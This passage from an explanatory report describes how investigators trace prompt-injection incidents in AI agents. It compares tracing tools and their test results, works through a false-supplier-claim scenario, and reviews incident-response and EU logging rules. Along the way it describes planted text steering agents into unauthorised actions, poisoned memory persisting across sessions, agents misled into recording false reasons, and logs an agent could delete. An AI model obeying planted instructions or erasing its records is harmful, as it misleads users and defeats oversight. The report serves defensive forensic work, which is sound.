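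The first stage builds a graph whose nodes are the user's request and the things the agent found or made, such as pages, emails and files. For each piece of reasoning, a language model extracts what the decision relied on, which operation the agent intended and what it expected to get. The software matches this to a successful tool call and draws a link. If the agent wrote that the release page required it to register a key, for example, the graph would link the page to the key. A later decision that relied on the key would extend the path, even if the call had no parameters.

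In the second stage, AgentTracer works out what the user authorised. A request is usually too short to list every permissible step, so the software adds general knowledge about 11 kinds of operation. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to summarise a payroll file if the total exceeds $1 million, and to send only the summary to an outside auditor. Finding and reading the file are permissible because the task requires both. The software then checks each call's action, target and any other conditions. Sending the summary to someone else would fail the check on the target, and sending the whole file would break the condition that only the summary be sent.

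Sometimes the user leaves the details to a document. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, AgentTracer lets that file supply the payee and the amount, but not new tasks. This is sensible, but AgentTracer would presumably also accept a false account number planted in the bill, because the user told the agent to take the payee from there.

The last stage starts at the suspicious call and follows unauthorised links backwards until there are no more. If the path ends at outside content, AgentTracer reports an injection and lists the content, the call that brought it in and the harmful calls in order. Otherwise it doesn't report one, because the agent may have made a mistake.

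### How well AgentTracer works

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 logs of successful attacks, half from the AgentDyn benchmark and half from InjecAgent. They hid these among five months of ordinary logs from the coding agent Codex, which contained 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls. The average attack had about three calls, so background calls outnumbered it by roughly 3,000 to 1.

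AgentTracer found the exact entry point in 94.17% of cases. It recovered 90.25% of the harmful calls on average (coverage), and 93.56% of the calls it returned belonged to the attack (path precision).

The background calls made the log realistically large but probably weren't the hardest part of the test. AgentTracer starts from a known suspicious call, so it can skip nearly all of the rest. In a separate test on 100 attacks, the researchers had a language model search the whole history instead. Entry-point accuracy fell only from 91% to 89%, though the analysis used 51% more tokens.

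Another 100 attacks served to compare AgentTracer with other methods, all using the same language model where they needed one:

| Method | Correct entry point | Coverage | Path precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, reading the log directly | 70% | 46% | 51% |
| OpenClaw, reading the log directly | 69% | 45% | 50% |
| Agent-BOM | 43% | 51% | 46% |
| NeuroTaint | 40% | 48% | 91% |
| AuthGraph | 68% | 88% | 75% |
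| ARGUS | 70% | 80% | 67% |
| AgentArmor | 76% | 94% | 54% |
| AgentTracer | 94% | 88% | 93% |

NeuroTaint, which *Ghost in the Agent* introduced, returned few irrelevant calls but missed about half of the attack. AgentArmor found more of the attack than AgentTracer, but nearly half of the calls it returned were irrelevant. Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some of these methods from published descriptions, so the originals might do better. The gap between AgentTracer and an agent that simply reads the log is still large.

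Every suspicious call in the test came from a successful injection. The researchers did run the authorisation check on 100 logs without attacks, where it wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%), but they didn't run the complete trace on suspicious calls with innocent causes. In 25 other steps in those logs, the agents strayed from the user's request. So we don't know how often AgentTracer would wrongly trace an agent's own mistake to a web page.

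### What AgentTracer needs from the log

AgentTracer relies heavily on the agent's recorded reasoning. When the researchers replaced the graph with one that linked calls in time order, entry-point accuracy fell from 91% to 74%, and coverage fell from 90% to 59%. If an agent doesn't save its reasoning, an investigator should expect results closer to the lower figures.

Saved reasoning can also be wrong about what influenced the agent. AgentTracer checks that a tool call matching the reasoning took place, but not that the stated reason for the call is true. Suppose planted text persuades the agent to write that the user asked for the key. The path might then end at the user's request, and AgentTracer would attribute the attack to the agent's own error. None of the reported tests measured this kind of deception.

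The log must also be complete and unaltered. An agent that can clear its working memory might also be able to delete its log, if the log is stored where the agent can write. And if planted text gets the agent to run a malicious program that changes files by itself, the log shows only the call that started the program.

Tracing an attack that lasts longer than one session requires an extra search. When a path ends at a saved memory, the investigator can look for the earlier call that wrote it and trace that session too. AgentTracer found the right entry point in more than 85% of 45 such cases, but Yao and colleagues consider the sample too small for a general conclusion.

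Finally, the attack has to end in a tool call that the user didn't authorise, which rules out manipulation confined to text. The false claim about pumps would be excluded even if the assistant itself had posted the comparison on the wiki, because it would have posted to the page the employee asked for, with one false sentence in the text.

### Graphs that cover more than one run

AgentTracer's graph covers what happened in the run. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader graph called Agent-BOM, named after the bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software. One of its two layers contains what an agent has available before a run, such as its models, prompts, tools, skills and long-term memory. The other contains what happens during the run, including the agent's goals, context, reasoning, decisions and actions. Links between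 the layers can show which saved memory entered a context, or which tool a decision used.

An auditor first finds where the suspicious content entered, then traces it backwards to its source and forwards to its effects. Finally, the auditor checks details recorded along the path, such as whether the user had approved an action. AgentTracer stops at the suspicious call, but the same planted text may also have changed a memory or reached another agent, so tracing forwards is a useful addition.

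Li and colleagues report that Agent-BOM reconstructed four staged attacks in OpenClaw, including one that poisoned an agent's memory in one session and caused harm in another. In Yao and colleagues' comparison, however, it found the entry point in only 43% of cases. Four attacks are too few to establish an accuracy rate. The data may also explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues used a plugin that built the graph while the agent was running, and an ordinary log may leave out much of what the graph needs.

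### From a false report to one line of code

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) presents Origin, a tool that can trace false text as well as harmful actions. Origin tries to find the function call in the application's source code that first brought the malicious content into the application. Function calls are the individual operations in a program, and trajectory logs don't normally record them. A single action in a trajectory log, such as "search the knowledge base", can involve many function calls.

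The main case involves GPT-Researcher, an application that searches for information and writes reports. A user asked whether Nvidia's stock price was going up and received a report containing false information. The application had used web pages and the user's knowledge base, so the analyst considered three explanations: the model had made the information up, someone had manipulated a web page, or someone had poisoned the knowledge base.

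The log contained the question, the research plan, links to web pages but not their text, and a record of requests to the model. Cai and colleagues say this was enough to rule out the first two explanations. Without the page text, that claim seems too strong, and the rest of the investigation depended on it.

The source code contained 1,895 calls through which outside content might have entered. The analyst used distinctive phrases in the log, such as "Starting research for", to find the code that had written them. Discarding calls on paths that couldn't lead to that code left 1,518. Checking those by hand would have taken hours because their names are uninformative; the call that turned out to be responsible is named `loader.load()`.

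Origin maps how data can flow through the code and sorts functions into groups by what they do. One group receives input, another plans and acts, a third retrieves stored information, and a fourth assembles prompts. The sorting needs some help from the developers, who in this case had to label 41 of the application's 607 functions. The analyst then proceeded as follows:

1. The analyst asked which data could flow from stored information into a prompt, and from there into an action. Origin returned 135 functions, of which 64 planned or acted and 8 retrieved stored information.
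2. The user had downloaded the false report as a PDF, so the analyst searched the 64 for functions that write files and chose the one that produces PDFs.
3. Three of the 8 retrieval functions looked relevant. They loaded documents from the user's computer, from cloud storage and from the application's memory. The user had said that the knowledge base was stored locally, which left one.
4. The analyst asked whether data could flow from that function to the PDF. Origin found four possible paths, one of which matched the incident.

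The analyst relied heavily on the queries to narrow 1,518 candidates to one, but also needed to know how the user had stored the files and received the report.

The analysis identifies a line of code that loads documents from a knowledge base, which can hold hundreds of them. If the application had logged the file name each time it ran that line, the analyst could have told the user which file to delete. Without that record, the analyst can tell the developers where to add one. To find the poisoned document, the user would need another method, such as RAGOrigin, which searches a whole collection.

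Cai and colleagues applied Origin to eight incidents in five applications: three in the chat assistant Quivr, two in GPT-Researcher and one each in aider, MetaGPT and SWE-agent. It led to the correct function call and no others every time. In one of the Quivr incidents, an attacker's chat message had entered the application's memory and later distorted an answer to another user. The analyst traced the answer back to the table of saved chats, then ran a second trace from that table to the function that had received the attacker's message.

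Three existing code-analysis tools did much worse, even though the researchers gave them the right entry point and they only had to confirm the path from it. Joern and CodeQL failed on all eight incidents, and Pysa found part of the path in one. But the evaluation doesn't show how quickly or reliably other analysts would succeed with Origin, because the researchers' trial with four recruited participants covered only the labelling of functions.

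Origin is also limited to applications whose code fixes the order of the steps. In an agent like OpenClaw, the model chooses each tool during the run, so the code shows which tools the agent could have used but not which ones it did. AgentTracer was designed for such agents.

If the manufacturer's assistant always searched, fetched pages and wrote an answer in that order, Origin could trace the false claim about pumps to the function that fetches pages. That would help an investigator who didn't yet know whether the claim had come from the web. But all 20 pages entered through that function, so Origin couldn't identify the supplier's page.

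### Why a correct guess is not a finding

Because long logs are tedious to read, an investigator may want to give one to a language model and ask what happened. In Yao and colleagues' comparison, accuracy was about 70% for Codex and OpenClaw, which suggests that this can be a useful start. Yun and colleagues' study of bank logs shows why the answer needs checking even when it sounds right.

In one case, an agent reads a bill containing an account number, sends money to that account and cites "in-3" as its source. The bill is a reasonable guess at what "in-3" means, but the label could also refer to something else the agent had received. An investigator needs the table linking labels to records to know which it was.

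Sonnet named the bill with and without the table, but without the table it was guessing. Of its 26 guesses in the 28 cases that needed the table, 4 were wrong, and an investigator could not have determined which four from the evidence. An investigator who reported all 26 as findings would have named the wrong source about 15% of the time.

With the table, Sonnet gave supported answers in 24 of the 28 cases. The table mainly provided support for answers that were already correct. Across all 64 cases in the study, the number of answers that the available evidence justified rose from 26 to 49, while the number that agreed with the full record rose only from 46 to 49.

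Asking a second model would not have solved the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna made unsupported claims in 21 of the 28 cases without the table, and 12 of those were correct. In 11 cases, both models made the same correct guess, so an investigator could have mistaken their agreement for confirmation.

The study covers one simulated bank, and neither model reasoned before answering, so newer models that do might be more careful. Yun and colleagues also wrote a simpler solution for this task, an ordinary program that searches the records for the account number and looks up the label in the table. The program answered correctly in all 64 cases with the table, and when the table was missing, it reported insufficient evidence in exactly the 28 cases where that was the right answer. Evidence can also contain injections aimed at an AI investigator, as Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prompt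 Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, and a program like this avoids that danger.

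## Responding to an incident when the origin is unknown

Suppose the partner firm tells the manufacturer on 5 October that a competitor holds the same certificate. By then, the manufacturer's 180-day log no longer covers the comparison the employee made on 1 March. The manufacturer has to respond without knowing which page caused the error, or whether any page did.

### What goes wrong at each stage

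Detection starts late because the false sentence looks like any other. Unusual actions are easier to notice. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute spotted odd data leaving a test system and contained the incident within an hour. But even actions can go unreported for months. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and the agency Services Australia heard about it 12 weeks later. Goli presents neither case as a prompt injection, but a false claim about a certificate would be even harder to notice.

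The manufacturer also can't tell which outputs were affected. If it knew which page carried the injection, it could list every session that had read it. Because it doesn't, it has to treat any output about pump suppliers as suspect, and perhaps outputs on other subjects too.

Removing one bad document may achieve little. Deleting the wiki page would leave the note in the employee's assistant and the quotation in the partner's document. In Motwani's simulations, most planted notes without source labels outlasted the documents they came from.

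Recovery is difficult because no backup is known to be clean. The manufacturer could restore the assistant's memory from a February backup, but a session before then may have saved a planted note that has had no effect so far. An older backup is more likely to be clean, but restoring it loses more legitimate notes.

### What the published guidance assumes

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), covers both prompt injection and poisoned memory. It tells investigators to collect interaction logs, system settings, model versions, network traffic, database queries and the model's raw output.

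For containment, CoSAI recommends resetting memory in systems that have it, quarantining the data sources of systems that retrieve documents, and disabling tools for agents. It also rightly calls for "forensic copies before containment", but this advice appears below the resets in the same table, so a team working down the table in a hurry could wipe the memory before copying it.

CoSAI's sample procedure for prompt injection begins with a scan of user inputs, retrieved documents and agent settings for known attack patterns. If the scan finds nothing, the procedure ends. Otherwise, responders decide whether the attack entered through the user's input, web content or the agent's configuration. The procedure has no branch for an unknown route. In the supplier case, the team would have only the finished text to scan, so the procedure would probably stop at the first step.

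The procedure for poisoned memory suits this case better because it starts from a suspicious memory, whatever its source. The team suspends access to the memory, sends analysts a snapshot, compares the entry with earlier harmless ones, and only then deletes or relabels it. The weak point is the detector, which looks for duplicates, shifts in meaning and signs of planted reasoning. It could miss an ordinary-looking note that the user prefers a certain pump supplier.

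A shorter government guide from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice and adds that containment should be reversible. This matters more when the team may be quarantining the wrong thing.

| Advice | Given by | If the source is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Copy evidence before containment | CoSAI | Works |
| Disable tools or require human approval | Both | Works, but does nothing about existing copies |
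| Reset the agent's memory | CoSAI | Works for that agent, at the cost of its legitimate notes |
| Quarantine the data source | CoSAI | The team has to guess, or quarantine every source |
| Block the malicious document, address or email | Isle of Man | Impossible until someone finds it |
| Return to a known good state | Both | Needs a date before which the system was clean |

### Saving the evidence and checking the claim

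The manufacturer should first copy whatever evidence still exists, including the emailed comparison in the colleague's mailbox, the wiki page with its edit history, the chatbot's document index, the assistant's notes and the remaining logs. It should also switch off automatic deletion, because a 180-day log goes back only to 8 April on the day the letter arrives, and the oldest day of entries is deleted each day after that. Before anyone contacts the supplier, someone should save two copies of the supplier's current page, one as a browser receives it and one as the assistant does. All this material can establish what the systems and the page contain in October, but not what they contained in March.

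The next step is to check the certificate with the organisation that issues it. More web pages or another AI answer aren't enough, because they may have the same source as the error. The issuer's register can establish that the claim is false, and the manufacturer can correct it without knowing its origin. The manufacturer can put a warning on the wiki page, remove the page from the chatbot's index and suspend the assistant's notes about suppliers, all of which are easy to undo.

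### Finding the copies

A search for "only certified supplier" will miss a document saying that no other firm has the certificate. It will also miss a purchasing memo that relies on the same false claim to reject two competitors for lacking certification, and that memo may never name the supplier. The manufacturer therefore needs to search for several wordings of the claim and for the competitors' names.

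The share of all copies that a search finds is its recall. The manufacturer can't calculate this directly because it doesn't know how many copies exist, but it can estimate the total from two different searches, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice:

estimated total = (copies found by search 1 × copies found by search 2) ÷ copies found by both

Suppose the search by wording finds 12 copies and the search by meaning finds 20, with 8 in common. The estimated total is 12 × 20 ÷ 8 = 30. The two searches found 24 different copies, so their combined recall is about 80%, and about six copies are still missing.

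The estimate assumes that the searches miss documents independently, but a heavily rewritten copy is likely to escape both, so the true number is probably above 30. The estimate also excludes copies outside the systems searched, such as those at the partner firm. The searches cannot show that the team has found every copy.

### Deciding what to quarantine

Other outputs may contain unnoticed errors from the same source. The manufacturer can quarantine these outputs by adding a warning and keeping them away from its AI systems, while leaving the text intact as evidence. It has to choose which outputs to quarantine by date, subject and shared source. The date range should start before 1 March, because the planted text may have been on the page for some time before the employee's assistant read it.

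Suppose the surviving log covers 3,000 outputs since 8 April (the figures here are invented) and lists the web addresses that assistants fetched, but not the text of the pages. Sixty of the outputs discuss suppliers from the original comparison. Checking an output's important claims against certificates, quotes and contracts takes perhaps 15 minutes, so the 60 would take 15 hours and all 3,000 would take 750. The manufacturer should also check any older documents about pump suppliers, for which it has no list of addresses.

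The later outputs may provide better evidence than the original one. Suppose 25 of the 60 discuss the pump supplier, and the assistants read the supplier's site for 14 of them. The false claim appears in nine of those 14 and in none of the other 11. If reading the site made no difference, all nine errors would be among those 14 only about 0.1% of the time.

The supplier's site is then very probably the source of the later errors, provided the assistants had not also read the wiki or one another's outputs. But a hidden instruction and an ordinary false statement on the site would produce the same pattern. The pattern also doesn't show what the site contained in March.

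### What to tell the partner firm

The manufacturer should write to the partner firm as soon as it has confirmed the error against the register, without waiting for the trace. The letter should quote the false sentence, give the correct fact and where to verify it, list other wordings of the claim, and state when the claim appeared in the wiki and the chatbot's answers. The partner can then search its own documents for the claim and warn anyone it sent those documents to. The manufacturer can show that it sent the warning, but usually not that every recipient acted on it.

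What the letter can responsibly include about the origin depends on the evidence:

| Evidence | What the manufacturer can report |
|---|---|
| The saved context contains a hidden instruction, and the claim disappears when the model runs without it | The instruction on the supplier's page caused the claim |
| An archived copy of the page from about 1 March contains the instruction, and a log shows that the assistant fetched the page | The instruction is the probable cause |
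| Later outputs repeat the claim mainly when an assistant has read the supplier's site | The site is the probable source of the later errors, but the origin of the March claim is not established |
| The page is clean today and no older copy exists | Origin not established |

"Origin not established" is a proper finding, and the manufacturer should list what it checked and which records were missing. It should not reword this as "no evidence of an attack", which would suggest that it ran a search capable of finding an attack and found none.

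### Who is responsible

Even the first row of the table identifies only a page, not a person. If an intruder wrote the instruction, the supplier is also a victim. The supplier benefits from the claim, which is a reason to ask questions, but a contractor paid by results would also benefit.

To identify who added the text to the page, an investigator would need the site's edit history to find the account, then login records to find who was using it. Several people may share the account, or an intruder may have taken it over. Even the person who added the text may not have meant to mislead anyone.

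CoSAI advises investigators to assess whether an attack was targeted or opportunistic, compare it with known threats and document the basis for any attribution. It also describes a memory attack that needs only ordinary conversations with an agent, which many people could have had. CoSAI calls this attack hard to attribute because the attacker needs no special access.

The manufacturer's first message should therefore ask the supplier to preserve its edit and access records, without accusing it of anything. A guilty supplier might delete the records anyway, so the manufacturer needs its own copy of the page before sending that message. Meanwhile, the manufacturer is responsible for correcting what it told the partner, whoever planted the text.

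### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as tools that screen job applicants. A general assistant comparing pump suppliers would not normally qualify. Under *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online text, high-risk systems must be able to automatically record events throughout their lifetime that are relevant to identifying risks and major changes, or to monitoring the system. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification and contains no general duty to save full prompts or fetched pages. For the recruiter's tool that obeyed hidden text in a CV, a log could show that the tool scored the CV but omit the text that changed the score.

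According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, companies that use high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for providers, the companies that supply the systems. Six months would not have been enough here, because a log from 1 March could have been deleted on 1 September, about five weeks before the partner's letter.

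None of these logging duties applies yet in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market before the date that applies to them generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

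The duty to report serious incidents is in a different part of the Act and has applied since 2 August 2026, under the general rule in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But it covers only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Until then, the duty probably has little practical effect.

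OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists the harms that count as serious: death or serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The false claim about pumps would not qualify by itself, but a longer chain of events could, because the definition covers an incident that "directly or indirectly leads to" such harm. The Commission quotes this definition in its draft guidance on reporting, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025).

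The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its AI system and the incident. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider only has to link the system to the harm, so it must report even if it can't find the planted text. It can send an incomplete report first. It must also tell the authorities before making any change that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which could easily include wiping an agent's memory.

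Some other reporting duties already apply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes a requirement for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers of software and connected devices to give an early warning of severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, as ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains. Depending on the product and the harm, an assistant's developer might have to report an injection under either set of rules, but the report could contain only the evidence that someone had already saved.

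### How much to log

Goli argues for fuller records that include where an agent's inputs came from, when it retrieved them, and whether they influenced a decision or entered memory. Without these details, investigators can reconstruct what an agent did but not reliably explain why. Software can easily record most of them, but investigators have to estimate influence afterwards using the tracing methods described earlier, which require the full text.

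Goli also accepts that not every agent needs the same logging, and contrasts agents that can move money with a low-risk one that summarises public documents. Logging the low-risk agent less is sensible for manipulated actions, but the assistant in the supplier case is almost exactly that kind of agent. A company following this advice might therefore save the least evidence where manipulated content is hardest to trace.

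Cost is probably not the best objection to saving every fetched page. Suppose 1,000 employees each make 20 requests a day, and each request fetches 10 pages of 100 kilobytes each. The pages would take up 20 gigabytes a day, or 3.6 terabytes over 180 days, which fits on one large hard drive. Managing and searching the archive would cost more than the drive, but a large company could afford it. CoSAI suggests setting retention goals when designing the system, so that storage limits don't determine what is kept.

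Privacy is a stronger objection. The Isle of Man guide suggests storing either a hash of the prompt or a copy with personal details and secrets masked. Masking is much better for tracing an injection because it would usually leave a hidden instruction readable.

A complete log is also a security risk because it is valuable to thieves and preserves the planted text, which could mislead an AI system that analyses the log. CoSAI recommends running AI forensic tools in isolation for this kind of reason.

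A reasonable compromise is to treat outside material differently from private conversations. The manufacturer could save public web pages in full, mask personal details in prompts, and restrict access to both. Emails are harder to handle because they are both private and a common route for injections, so the manufacturer may need to delete them sooner.

How long to keep logs depends on how long errors take to surface. Suppose half of them surface within 60 days, and half of the remainder in each 60 days after that. A 30-day log would then cover 29% of investigations, a 180-day log 88% and a 360-day log 98%. These figures are invented, but any similar pattern would make the first few months of storage far more useful than the later ones, while the privacy risk lasts as long as the text exists.
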